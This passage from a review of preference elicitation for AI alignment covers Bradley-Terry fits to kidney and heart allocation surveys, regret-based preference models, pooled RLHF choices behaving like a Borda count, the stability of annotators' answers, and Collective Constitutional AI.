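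The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the 8,092 choices. This form of the model gives each profile a positive score p, which is the exponential of the additive score used earlier, and the probability of choosing profile i over profile j is p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). The top profile scored 1 and the runner-up, a young light drinker with a history of cancer, scored 0.236, so the model predicts that people choose the top profile over the runner-up about 81% of the time.

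The scores describe how often people prefer one patient to another, not how strongly, so Freedman and colleagues warn against concluding that the first patient's life matters four times as much. If nearly everyone would give a kidney to a patient who gains 10.1 years rather than one who gains 10, the model will give the two patients very different scores, even if everyone considers the difference slight.

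Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants and uses the scores only to choose between equally large solutions, because they had no data on how people would weigh two patients of one kind against three of another. In simulations covering five years, the algorithm matched about 62% of patients with or without the scores. With the scores, patients with the top profile received a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the effect was on pairs with hard-to-match blood types.

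When the researchers replaced the fitted scores with evenly spaced ones between 1 and 0.993, keeping the profiles in the same order, the results barely changed. The order therefore mattered much more than the size of the gaps between scores. This is reassuring for tie-breaking, but it would not apply to a hospital that ranks patients by adding up weighted features, because the sizes of the weights determine how many years of waiting offset a given risk of death.

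Researchers can ask everyone about all 28 pairs of eight profiles, but they can't ask about every combination of six continuous quantities. Zilberstein and colleagues used an adaptive method, which chooses each question based on earlier answers. It assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the six outcomes. Each answer rules out some sets of weights, and the next pair divides those that remain. After at most 30 such questions, a second phase eliminates candidates from a fixed list until it reaches the target precision. The researchers prove that without the weighted-sum assumption or a similar restriction, the information needed to find the best outcome can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

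Twenty-six people finished the survey, answering between 17 and 74 questions each, with an average of 39.8. The researchers excluded another 22 people, who gave up after an average of 8.3 questions. The researchers had circulated the survey in academic communities, and 14 of the 26 people who finished held doctorates. On average, these 26 gave a weight of 0.37 to years of life gained, 0.28 to survival on the waiting list, 0.12 to the overall transplant rate, 0.10 to transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients, 0.09 to transplants for socio-economically disadvantaged patients, and 0.04 to transport distance.

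### Testing on held-out choices

An adaptive procedure always produces a set of weights, even if the respondent answers at random. It asks only questions whose answers are not already implied by earlier replies, so the replies can never contradict each other. Shi and Knox, who fit weights in a similar way, count this as an advantage. But it also means that the absence of contradictions is no evidence that the respondent has stable priorities. That evidence has to come from other sources, such as repeated questions or choices not used in the fitting.

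Zilberstein and colleagues gave each respondent ten more random pairs. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of these answers exactly, or 80.0% excluding the 12 "too close to call" answers. Guessing would get half of the remaining answers right. Accuracy rises to 91.2% if predictions that favour the rejected option by at most 0.1 also count as correct, on a scale with a maximum score of 1. This more lenient test helps show whether the errors concern close calls.

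The researchers also tested whether a weighted sum was too simple. Thirteen respondents had explained some of their choices in writing, and the researchers gave three language models these explanations and the respondents' earlier answers. The best model correctly predicted 79.2% of the held-out answers when it was also given the fitted weights as a hint, while the weights alone predicted 82.3%. The gap is only four answers out of 130 (ten per person), so it is safer to conclude that the explanations did not help these models than that people's values really are weighted sums.

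The researchers then averaged the respondents' weights and trained an allocation policy on the result, using American transplant records from early 2019. In a simulation of the rest of that year, the policy achieved 95% of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current American policy. These percentages measure success by the respondents' average weights, so they don't show whether those weights are the right objective. A simple rule that always picked the patient with the most years to gain, and needed no survey, reached 92%. The elicited weights made the clearest difference for patients from disadvantaged communities, 66.2% of whom received a heart under the trained policy, compared with 60.8% under the simple rule.

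### Partial return and regret

Bradley-Terry compares the scores of two options, but when the options are sequences of actions, such as two routes a robot might take, developers also have to decide what the score of a sequence is. Most assume that people go by partial return, the sum of the rewards r collected along the part of the route they see:

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(partial return of 2 − partial return of 1))

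An alternative assumes that people go by regret, meaning how far each action fell short of the best one available. Let V(s) be the highest total reward still obtainable from situation s, and Q(s, a) the highest total obtainable after taking action a there. Then

regret = sum over all steps of [ V(s) − Q(s, a) ]

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(regret of 1 − regret of 2))

Suppose a delivery vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin it picks up, and gains 50 on reaching its destination, which is six squares away. On path 1 it moves three squares in the wrong direction and collects two coins, for a partial return of −3 + 2 = −1. On path 2 it moves three squares towards the destination and collects no coins, for a partial return of −3. The partial-return model predicts that stakeholders will choose path 1 in 88% of comparisons.

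The best possible total from the start is 50 − 6 = 44. After path 1 the vehicle is nine squares away and can still earn 41, for a total of 40 and a regret of 4. After path 2 it can still earn 47, for a total of 44 and a regret of 0. The regret model predicts that people will choose path 1 only 2% of the time. A developer who assumes partial return may explain people's choice of path 2 by fitting a reward function that penalises coins, because path 2 passes them up.

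Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier work by Knox and others in which regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did and led to better reward functions. Partial return remains common because it is simpler to work with. The distinction mostly disappears when people compare single answers from a language model, as they do in most RLHF. It matters again for models that carry out long tasks, where someone might judge the first half of an attempt by what it has achieved or by how sensibly the model is going about it.

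### Teaching people to choose as the model assumes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit the preference model the algorithm assumes, rather than looking for a better model. They taught participants the rules and rewards of a delivery game like the one above and asked them to compare short paths. Because everyone had learned the same rewards, the researchers knew the correct reward function and could check whether an algorithm recovered it from the choices.

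They tried three interventions. The first displayed each path's partial return or regret next to it, which is possible only when the rewards are already known. The second trained people to calculate one of these quantities and choose by it. The third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret). They repeated the training experiment, this time having people choose between paths in a new game after the lesson. They also repeated the wording experiment in a game with an element of chance, where they targeted a third model as well, based on how much a path improves a player's expected total.

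| Intervention | Target | Did choices move towards it? | Was the learned reward better than the control group's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity displayed | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Quantity displayed | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | No | Yes |
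| New question | Partial return | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, game with chance | Change in expected total | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, game with chance | Regret | Not significantly | Mixed |

Display and training clearly changed how people chose. The effect of regret training did not carry over to a new game, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning new rules tired people out. In the game with chance, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to steer people towards the expected total but significantly moved them towards regret. Closer agreement with the assumed model did not guarantee a better reward function. Training people on partial return brought their choices closer to the model but produced a worse reward function. Regret training before a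 new game produced a better reward function, even though people's choices did not agree more closely with the model.

The display experiment had about 40 people per group, but the others had only nine or ten. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 participants in the first training experiment and 33 of 60 in the first wording experiment for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. In the training experiment, the exclusions were uneven across the groups they compared, removing 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group that learned regret.

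Whether such interventions improve measurement or simply train the respondent depends on whether there is something fixed to measure. In the delivery game, the researchers set the rewards, so teaching people to report them in a form the algorithm could use seems like a way to improve measurement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend this and say they do not seek to change anyone's underlying reward function. But because they supplied that function themselves, their experiments could not test whether the training would change a person's own values.

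Nobody knows in advance which patient should get a kidney. If the hospital asks "Who would benefit more from the kidney?" instead of "Who should get the kidney?", the answers will probably be more consistent and easier to fit, because the new question leaves out waiting time and desert. But the hospital will then have measured a medical judgement, which it may mistake for a moral one. Changing the wording is defensible when it removes an ambiguity that respondents themselves would want removed. If the hospital's designers use the wording to decide for respondents which considerations count, they put their own view into the data. Respondents may do something similar on their own initiative. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman, Ho and Kool in which people who believed they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm they thought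 desirable.

### Pooled choices and the Borda count

RLHF usually fits one reward model to everyone's choices together. Suppose the hospital asks its community about three policies. Policy A ranks patients by waiting time, policy B combines waiting time with medical benefit, and policy C uses medical benefit alone. Of the respondents, 51% rank the policies A, B, C from best to worst, and 49% rank them B, C, A. A majority therefore prefers A to both B and C, and everyone prefers B to C.

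If the hospital collects the same number of choices for each pair and fits a single Bradley-Terry model, B ranks first. With A's score set at 0, B gets about 0.71 and C about −0.80.

| Pair | Share who prefer the first | Share the pooled model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 51% | 33% |
| A or C | 51% | 69% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

At the best-fitting scores, the derivative of the total penalty with respect to each score is zero, which happens exactly when each option's predicted wins, summed over its pairs, equal its actual wins. The model must therefore match the totals but can be wrong about individual pairs. A's two shares add up to 1.02, B's to 1.49 (49% against A and 100% against C), and C's to 0.49. An option with a higher score always has a higher predicted total, so the scores must rank B first, then A, then C.

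The same totals define the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to the second and 0 to the last. For every 100 voters, A gets 102 points, B gets 149 and C gets 49. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in 2024 that this link holds generally for a regularised Bradley-Terry fit when the data contain hidden context. Hidden context is anything unrecorded that affects people's answers, such as which camp a respondent belongs to.

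B is a reasonable winner in some ways, since nobody ranks it last and 49% rank A last. But the result depends on decisions about the survey that look technical. If the hospital drops policy C, which nobody ranks first, A beats B by 51% to 49%. A also wins if the hospital keeps C but never asks anyone to compare it with B. An election official would have to justify such decisions about the voting rule and the list of candidates, but a team that pools its annotators' choices may not know that it has picked a voting rule.

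### Which voting axioms a learned reward can satisfy

Social choice theorists, who study mathematically how groups combine their preferences, judge voting rules by axioms, which are conditions that a fair rule ought to meet. Two of these axioms apply directly to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that the rewards agree with the majority on every pair, provided that the majority preferences do not form a cycle. The pooled fit for the three policies satisfies Pareto optimality, since it scores B above C, but violates pairwise majority consistency, since it scores B above A.

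*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reviews what is known about rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, as in the kidney and heart studies. Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that fitting such a reward with Bradley-Terry, or with any of a broad class of similar penalties, can violate both Pareto optimality and majority consistency. The fitted reward can rank b above a even when everyone prefers a. Hollender and Kraiczy found that allowing powers and products of the features, up to some limit, does not remove the problem. Pareto optimality holds if the comparisons evenly cover all directions of difference between options, but majority consistency still fails.

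Sometimes no set of weights can satisfy the axioms. Suppose the designers choose length as the only feature for comparing a short, a medium and a long answer to a patient's question. A weighted sum can then rank the shortest or the longest answer first, but never the medium one, even if everyone likes it best.

Nasipuri and colleagues measure how far a set of preferences departs from what the features can represent. They add a correction to each option's reward and compute the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms, excluding some majority preferences where these form a cycle. The corrections exist only for options that people have already compared, so they cannot help with new answers. A second version therefore also penalises the uncorrected weighted sum of features for each unanimous or majority preference it gets wrong. On a dataset of human judgements, this reduced violations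 by about 16% compared with an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. Checking either axiom requires several people's judgements on the same pair, so a developer who uses one annotator per comparison cannot tell whether the reward model agrees with the majority.

### Keeping respondents apart

Pooling people's choices matters more when they disagree. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) studied how people would prioritise COVID-19 patients. Although the group was not demographically diverse, 128 of the 193 participants gave a series of answers that nobody else gave. Careless answers also create unique series, so this figure somewhat overstates real disagreement, but one set of weights could still hardly describe all 193 people.

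In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) modelled each person's views separately and combined them only at the final step. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit whose volunteers drive donated food to organisations that need it. The dispatching algorithm decided who received each donation and how far a volunteer would drive, which often meant trading equity against efficiency. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a model of their own views. For every donation, each person's model ranked the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings into recommendations for the staff.

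In tests on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Participants were confident that their models represented their beliefs, and building the models exposed inconsistencies in how staff made decisions. Lee and colleagues add that how a person builds a model may influence the beliefs it represents. They openly chose the same voting rule that a pooled fit applies by accident. Because the individual models still exist, the organisation could switch to another rule without asking anyone again.

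Zilberstein and colleagues also fitted weights for each person separately, then averaged them. Averaging maximises the respondents' total utility if their utility scales are comparable, but it can hide a minority's strong preferences. The weight for biologically disadvantaged patients averaged 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Because weights can't be negative, most respondents must have given this group less than 0.10 and a few much more.

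Another option is to learn more than one rule. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) groups people with similar priorities into clusters and learns separate weights and a separate policy for each cluster. The paper assumes that people largely agree on what each value means and differ in how much it matters to them, and it evaluates the method in artificial environments. The approach could suit an assistant that talks to one patient at a time, but it cannot decide who receives a kidney, because respondents who favour waiting time and respondents who favour medical benefit have to live with the same decision.

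## Whether answers express stable preferences

Fitting weights to people's choices assumes that the choices reflect preferences that would stay the same on another day or if the question were worded differently. Behavioural scientists have doubted this since the 1960s. Researchers have recently begun to test it on the kinds of answers that developers use to train AI systems, and have found a good deal of inconsistency. This inconsistency is harder to interpret, because a careless respondent and a thoughtful but torn one can give the same answers.

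### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the same people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the earlier and later answers were only weakly correlated, which suggested that many respondents had answered without having an opinion. Such answers are called non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues explain in their review of this research that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an option sharply changes the distribution of answers. Non-attitudes also don't predict what people do or fit with their other opinions.

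Someone can also care about a question without having an answer ready. They then construct a preference while answering, and how the question is asked affects the result. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports the classic demonstration, three gambling experiments with 261 male undergraduates. Participants chose between paired bets, one with a higher chance of winning and the other with a larger prize. Later they put a price on each bet separately. The researchers varied whether participants named a selling price or a buying price, and whether they played the bets for real or earned an hourly wage.

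Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people who chose the safer of two bets often put a higher price on the riskier one. Suppose the safer bet pays $4 with a 90% chance and the riskier bet pays $12 with a 30% chance, so both are worth $3.60 on average. A participant chooses the safer bet, but prices it at $3.50 and the riskier one at $5. If she had used a single scale of worth for both answers, she would have chosen the bet she priced higher. A dealer could exploit this by selling her the riskier bet for $5, swapping it for the safer bet she prefers, and buying that back for $3.50. She would end up with no bet and $1.50 less.

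Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the reversal to how people do the two tasks. To price a bet, people start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards for the odds, so the prize dominates. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the prize has less influence. Inexperience does not seem to be the cause, since *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reported the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

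Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviewed two decades of such work and asked how preferences can be defined, and in what sense they exist, if different ways of eliciting them rank the same options differently. Baruch Fischhoff had put the question more bluntly in the title of a 1991 article, *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* He described a range of assumptions that researchers make. At one end, people already have a value for any question they might be asked. At the other, they have a few basic values and must work out what these imply for each new question.

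Developers collect both comparisons and ratings as training data, and the format can affect which preferences people express. A hospital might learn different weights for patients' characteristics if it asks people to choose between two kidney patients than if it asks them to rate each patient from 0 to 100. Repeating the survey in the same format would not reveal the problem, because each format could give the same result every time.

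### Asking about the same patients again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested stability directly by giving people 60 pairs of hypothetical kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the features in a different order and the patients sometimes on opposite sides of the screen. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

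People's answers on easy pairs were about 99% stable. On controversial pairs, the researchers reported that people changed around 10–18% of their answers, although the averages for individual pairs range only from about 10% to 14%. In one of these pairs, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and expected working hours. Across all answers to this pair, people chose A 53% of the time, and individuals departed from their own usual answer about 14% of the time.

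Close decisions explain this better than haste or slips do. In the larger study, people were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also spent longer on the answers that broke with their usual choice, an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for the pair above. When the researchers fitted weights to each person's answers, people were less stable on pairs in which the two patients had similar scores.

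Boerstler and colleagues point out that close calls are also the most informative questions, because they show where a person draws the line. An adaptive survey, such as the one on heart transplants, selects informative questions, so it is likely to include many close calls, which people answer least reliably.

The larger study by Keswani and colleagues had up to five sessions, on average about 45 hours apart. Of 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and the results cover only them. Six of the 60 pairs appeared twice in every session, so most participants answered each of these six to ten times. The researchers measured response stability for each pair:

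response stability = times the person gave their more common answer / times the pair appeared

Someone who picks patient A in eight of ten showings has a stability of 0.8. On average, participants gave their less common answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. Their answers were most stable when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less stable when equal numbers favoured each.

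These percentages are closer to chance than they appear. The researchers identify each person's more common answer afterwards, so someone who tossed a coin every time would still match it about 62% of the time over ten showings and 66% over six. Instability of 20% is therefore more than halfway from perfect consistency to chance.

The researchers also measured model stability, which compares a person's apparent decision rule across sessions. They fitted a simple model to the 60 answers from each session and had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random pairs:

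model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.7. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

Some of the disagreement between sessions comes from fitting the models, because 60 answers are too few to determine a person's weights exactly. Boerstler and colleagues estimated this effect by simulating respondents who always followed a fixed rule. Models of these respondents agreed across sessions 88–89% of the time, compared with about 80% for real people. By this estimate, more than half of the disagreement would have appeared even if nobody had changed their mind.

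Models of different people, each fitted to all of one person's sessions, agreed 73–75% of the time. Models of the same person, each fitted to a single session, agreed only slightly more often. The single-session models had less data and so more fitting error, which means the comparison probably understates how consistent people are.

Keswani and colleagues found that model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12. This correlation is weak, but it is better evidence of real change in preferences than the disagreement itself, because fitting error should not increase with the time between sessions.

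The 147 participants with above-median stability on both measures relied on few features and leaned more heavily on their favourite one as the sessions went on. The 153 with below-median stability on both used many features and kept changing how much each one mattered. Another 55 gave unstable answers, although their fitted models stayed similar.

Each of these patterns has more than one possible explanation. Someone who narrows their attention to one feature may have worked out what they care about, or may be tired. Shifting weights may mean that a person is guessing or that they are considering each case afresh. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which is happening from choices alone, even when they collect them over several sessions.

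Unstable participants were also harder to predict. When the researchers trained a separate Bradley-Terry neural network for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. When they trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on pooled answers, the gap was 5 points, but GPT-2 made more errors in every group.

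A model can have a higher error rate even if it has learned the right weights. If someone departs from a fixed rule at random 15% of the time, a model that has learned the rule perfectly will still mispredict 15% of their answers. But in three of four tests, error for the participants who were unstable on both measures also rose with the number of questions since training. Unlike random departures, a gradual change in how people decide would produce that trend.

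### What random flips do to a fitted reward

Suppose a fully attentive respondent would choose patient A over patient B 90% of the time, but 15% of her answers flip at random because of slips or wandering attention. The survey then records A in

0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78

or 78% of cases. In a Bradley-Terry fit, the difference between the two patients' scores should be the true log-odds, ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20. The recorded answers give ln(0.78 / 0.22) = 1.27, which is 42% too small. Asking more people would not help, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of 78%, not of 90%.

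The same flip rate has a different effect on preferences of different strengths:

| True share choosing A | Recorded share | True log-odds | Fitted log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 75% | 67.5% | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 78% | 2.20 | 1.27 |
| 99% | 84.3% | 4.60 | 1.68 |

Preferences stay in the same order, but strong ones shrink more than weak ones. A 90% preference has twice the log-odds of a 75% preference, yet after the flips it appears only about 1.7 times as strong. A hospital that adds up weighted features would therefore give too little weight to whatever people feel most strongly about. Noise can also distort the balance between two learned scores. If people judge factual accuracy consistently and moral acceptability inconsistently, and a developer adds the two scores, the moral score will count for less than people intended.

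A developer who knows the flip rate can reverse the calculation: (0.78 − 0.15) / (1 − 2 × 0.15) = 0.90. Estimating the rate requires asking people the same question more than once. With a 15% flip rate, even someone with a completely firm view will give two different answers about 26% of the time.

This correction assumes that flips are equally common on every question. In the kidney studies, they were rare on easy pairs and much more common on close ones, as the Bradley-Terry model would predict even if no one made slips. Choosing the same patient 86% of the time is consistent with a stable score difference of 1.8 between the two patients. A developer who treated all of a respondent's flips as errors and corrected for them would conclude that the respondent was surer than they are.

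### Sorting annotations by their consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of annotator answers. A non-attitude contains no information about values, so developers should exclude it or give it little weight. A constructed preference contains some information about values but may not carry over to another context. A measurement artefact comes from the procedure, for instance when an annotator misunderstands the scale. A genuine preference reflects a real attitude, which may be only partly formed.

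To tell them apart, the researchers propose four consistency tests:

| Test | What the researcher does | What inconsistency suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Shows the same item at another time | A non-attitude |
| Framing | Rewords the item without changing its meaning | A constructed preference |
| Order | Changes the order of presentation | A mental shortcut or a lack of care |
| Cross-item | Asks about different items that involve the same value | No coherent position, or a partly formed one |

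They applied the temporal test to PRISM, a dataset in which people rated language models' replies in conversation. They found 44 cases where the same person had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. One could reasonably call that answer balanced or evasive. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

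The researchers looked only at inconsistent cases, so the 57% figure is not the share of all annotations that are non-attitudes. The classification also depended on their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, which is why they counted every inconsistency on greetings and thanks as a non-attitude. Estimates of the rate of inconsistency depend heavily on which pairs of ratings one counts. The main analysis of PRISM found differences of at least 15 points in 20% of 683 similar pairs, whereas a robustness check with the same similarity threshold found them in 55% of 43,933 pairs.

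For the framing test, the researchers used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. On three pairs of prompts that a single researcher had judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. But some of the researcher's judgments are debatable. In one pair, only one prompt says that the weaknesses in an app should not be exploited, so an annotator who rated that prompt as less harmful may have been responding to a real difference between the two.

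### What a consistency filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues also studied how inconsistent annotators affect a group's verdict. They measured inconsistency in PluriHarms by taking the variance of an annotator's ratings within one theme, such as privacy, and dividing it by the variance expected if that annotator's ratings were grouped at random. Annotators above the median on this ratio rated prompts 13 points less harmful, on average, than those below it.

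The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators and took each panel's majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their detailed results, however, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. These add up to 28 prompts, which would be 18.6% of a set of about 150, so the reported figure may combine the results of both filters.

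A more serious problem is that the measure does not test whether people repeat their answers. Suppose one prompt asks how a school stores its pupils' grades and another asks for a particular pupil's home address. An annotator who rates them 5 and 95 has high variance within the privacy theme, while one who rates both 90, because both involve children's data, has low variance. The filter would favour the second annotator, although the first has drawn a sensible distinction. Some of the 13-point gap could therefore come from whether people judge a request by its details or by its topic.

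If so, removing the "inconsistent" annotators would remove a more permissive point of view and could make a trained model refuse more requests. This could happen even though the filter would not obviously exclude a particular social group, since demographic traits barely predicted who was inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

The kidney data suggest a similar risk. Keswani and colleagues found that people who considered more features gave less stable answers. If the hospital kept only its most consistent respondents, it would give more influence to people with simple rules, such as always choosing the patient with more years to gain. It would lose some of the people who struggled to balance waiting time, dependents and medical benefit.

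Inconsistent answers can also be honest. A respondent who regards two patients as equally deserving may choose differently on different days without changing her principles. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on. Her answers need different treatment from those of the annotator who scored a greeting at both 10 and 100.

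It is safer to exclude people for failing attention checks, because these questions have an obvious answer. In the kidney survey, one such question included a patient who would gain no years of life and was certain to reject the organ. When people who pass the checks give conflicting answers, the hospital could keep those answers in the data as a sign that the choice was close, or show people the conflict and ask about it, as in a reflective interview.

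### One word for several values

People can answer consistently and still mean different things by the same word. For the PRISM dataset, 1,500 participants in 75 countries each wrote two to five sentences telling an AI model how to behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted these instructions by the values they mention. They found truthfulness in 49% of the instructions and no other value in more than 23%.

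Most people who asked for truthfulness simply used words such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who elaborated wanted different things. Some wanted the model to present all sides so they could make up their own minds. Others wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, and a smaller group referred to scientific processes such as peer review. Some asked for knowledge even if it is unpopular, or rejected political correctness and censorship.

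Suppose a patient asks a hospital's AI assistant about a diet that most kidney specialists advise against. A respondent who wants to hear all sides will prefer an answer that also presents the supporters' case fairly, while one who wants expert consensus will prefer an answer that reports only the specialists' advice. In an RLHF comparison they would choose different answers, and the reward model would learn from both choices without any record that both people wanted the truth. Both would endorse a written principle such as "be truthful", but that would leave the model to resolve their disagreement over which answer to give.

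Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't say how many people held each view of truth, and their other counts depend on judgement. When a second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The participants were all English-speaking crowdworkers. They wrote about 40 words on average, so they probably mentioned what came to mind first.

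Respondents also disagreed about some values. Among those who mentioned whether a model should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Many attached conditions, for example that it should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". A single comparison between two answers cannot capture such a rule, which has a default and an exception.

Psychologists who design tests would call the problem with "truthful" a failure of measurement invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. To find such differences, researchers have to ask people how they interpret the question or check statistically whether it works differently across groups.

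### When choices and reasons conflict

Asking for reasons can clear up some of this ambiguity, but the reasons may not match the choices. *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022) examines a 2020 consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, in which 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies and could explain their choices in writing. Four annotators identified the values in these explanations, and the researchers analysed five of those values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

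To estimate values from choices alone, the researchers listed which values were relevant to each policy, then scored each value by totaling the points a person had assigned to the policies it was relevant to. The results depended on the list as much as on people's choices. Cost-effectiveness was listed for all six policies, so it received the full 100 points and ranked first, or tied for first, for everyone.

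Siebert and colleagues then gave priority to the written reasons, drawing on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. Suppose a resident gives 70 points to having the municipality take the lead and 30 to building large energy plants in a few places. Both choices count toward cost-effectiveness, which gets 100 points, but only the first counts toward leadership, which gets 70. She explains the first choice by saying somebody has to take charge, and she never mentions cost. The method therefore treats cost as irrelevant to that choice and subtracts 70 points from cost-effectiveness, which leaves leadership ahead by 70 to 30.

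Two evaluators read participants' choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, a combination of methods that favoured the explanations matched their judgement 3.31 times as often as a ranking based on choices alone did. This comparison was easy to win because the evaluators had read the same explanations that the method relied on, and the choice-only ranking had put cost-effectiveness first for everybody. Rankings based on explanations alone also did well. The evaluators agreed with each other on only 45% of the comparisons that both had judged, and nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right.

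If the resident doesn't mention cost, she may also not care about it, or she may have thought it too obvious to mention. The reasons people do give don't always describe how they decide. At the end of the kidney survey, Keswani and colleagues asked participants how much each feature had influenced them. The self-reported scores differed most from the fitted scores among people who gave stable answers, probably because these people relied on few features but listed more of them as important. They may have misjudged their own reasoning, or they may have reported what they thought ought to matter. The hospital would want to know which, because in the second case the self-reports might reflect their values better than the fitted scores do.

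Consistency tests would not have raised the question, because these people passed them. Such tests would also fail to detect an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative", or a respondent whose view is the product of outside influence. Coordinators who came to favour parents after a year with the hospital's software could pass tests that reorder the features or reword the question as easily as coordinators who had always favoured parents.

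## Writing a model's principles from public input

Developers can also ask people for principles directly instead of inferring values from their choices. Anyone can read a sentence such as "The AI should present all sides", vote on it and object to its wording, whereas few people could object to a weight in a reward model. To turn the public's sentences into a constitution, somebody has to choose among them, merge and reword them, and decide what the model should do when two of them conflict. In most projects so far, the developer or the researchers have made many of these decisions.

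### Collective Constitutional AI

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the first controlled test of a constitution based on public input. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, trained two language models on the same data with the same settings, changing only the constitution. One model used a Public constitution and the other used a Standard one, the list of principles that Anthropic used for its Claude models at the time.

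The Public constitution came from 1,002 adults in the United States, whom the researchers selected to represent the population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never read or talked about generative AI, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data. They could not balance the sample by race because the survey company did not track it.

Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. Together they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

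The researchers influenced the list at the start and end of the process. They opened the vote with 21 statements of their own, seven of them inspired by the Standard constitution, because pilot participants who saw no examples often proposed things outside the project's scope. Afterwards they removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no way to report anything. An agent that can send email could report illegal activity, so a developer who applied the same filter today would exclude a real policy question.

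### Group-aware consensus

Ranking the statements by total votes would have let a large group outvote a small one. The researchers therefore looked for statements that appealed to people who otherwise voted differently. Software placed each participant on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, then divided the map into clusters of people who voted alike. It found two clusters. The score of a statement s, its group-aware consensus, multiplies the levels of agreement in the groups:

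GAC(s) = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2) × …

Each P is the estimated probability that a random member of that group votes "agree". A pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

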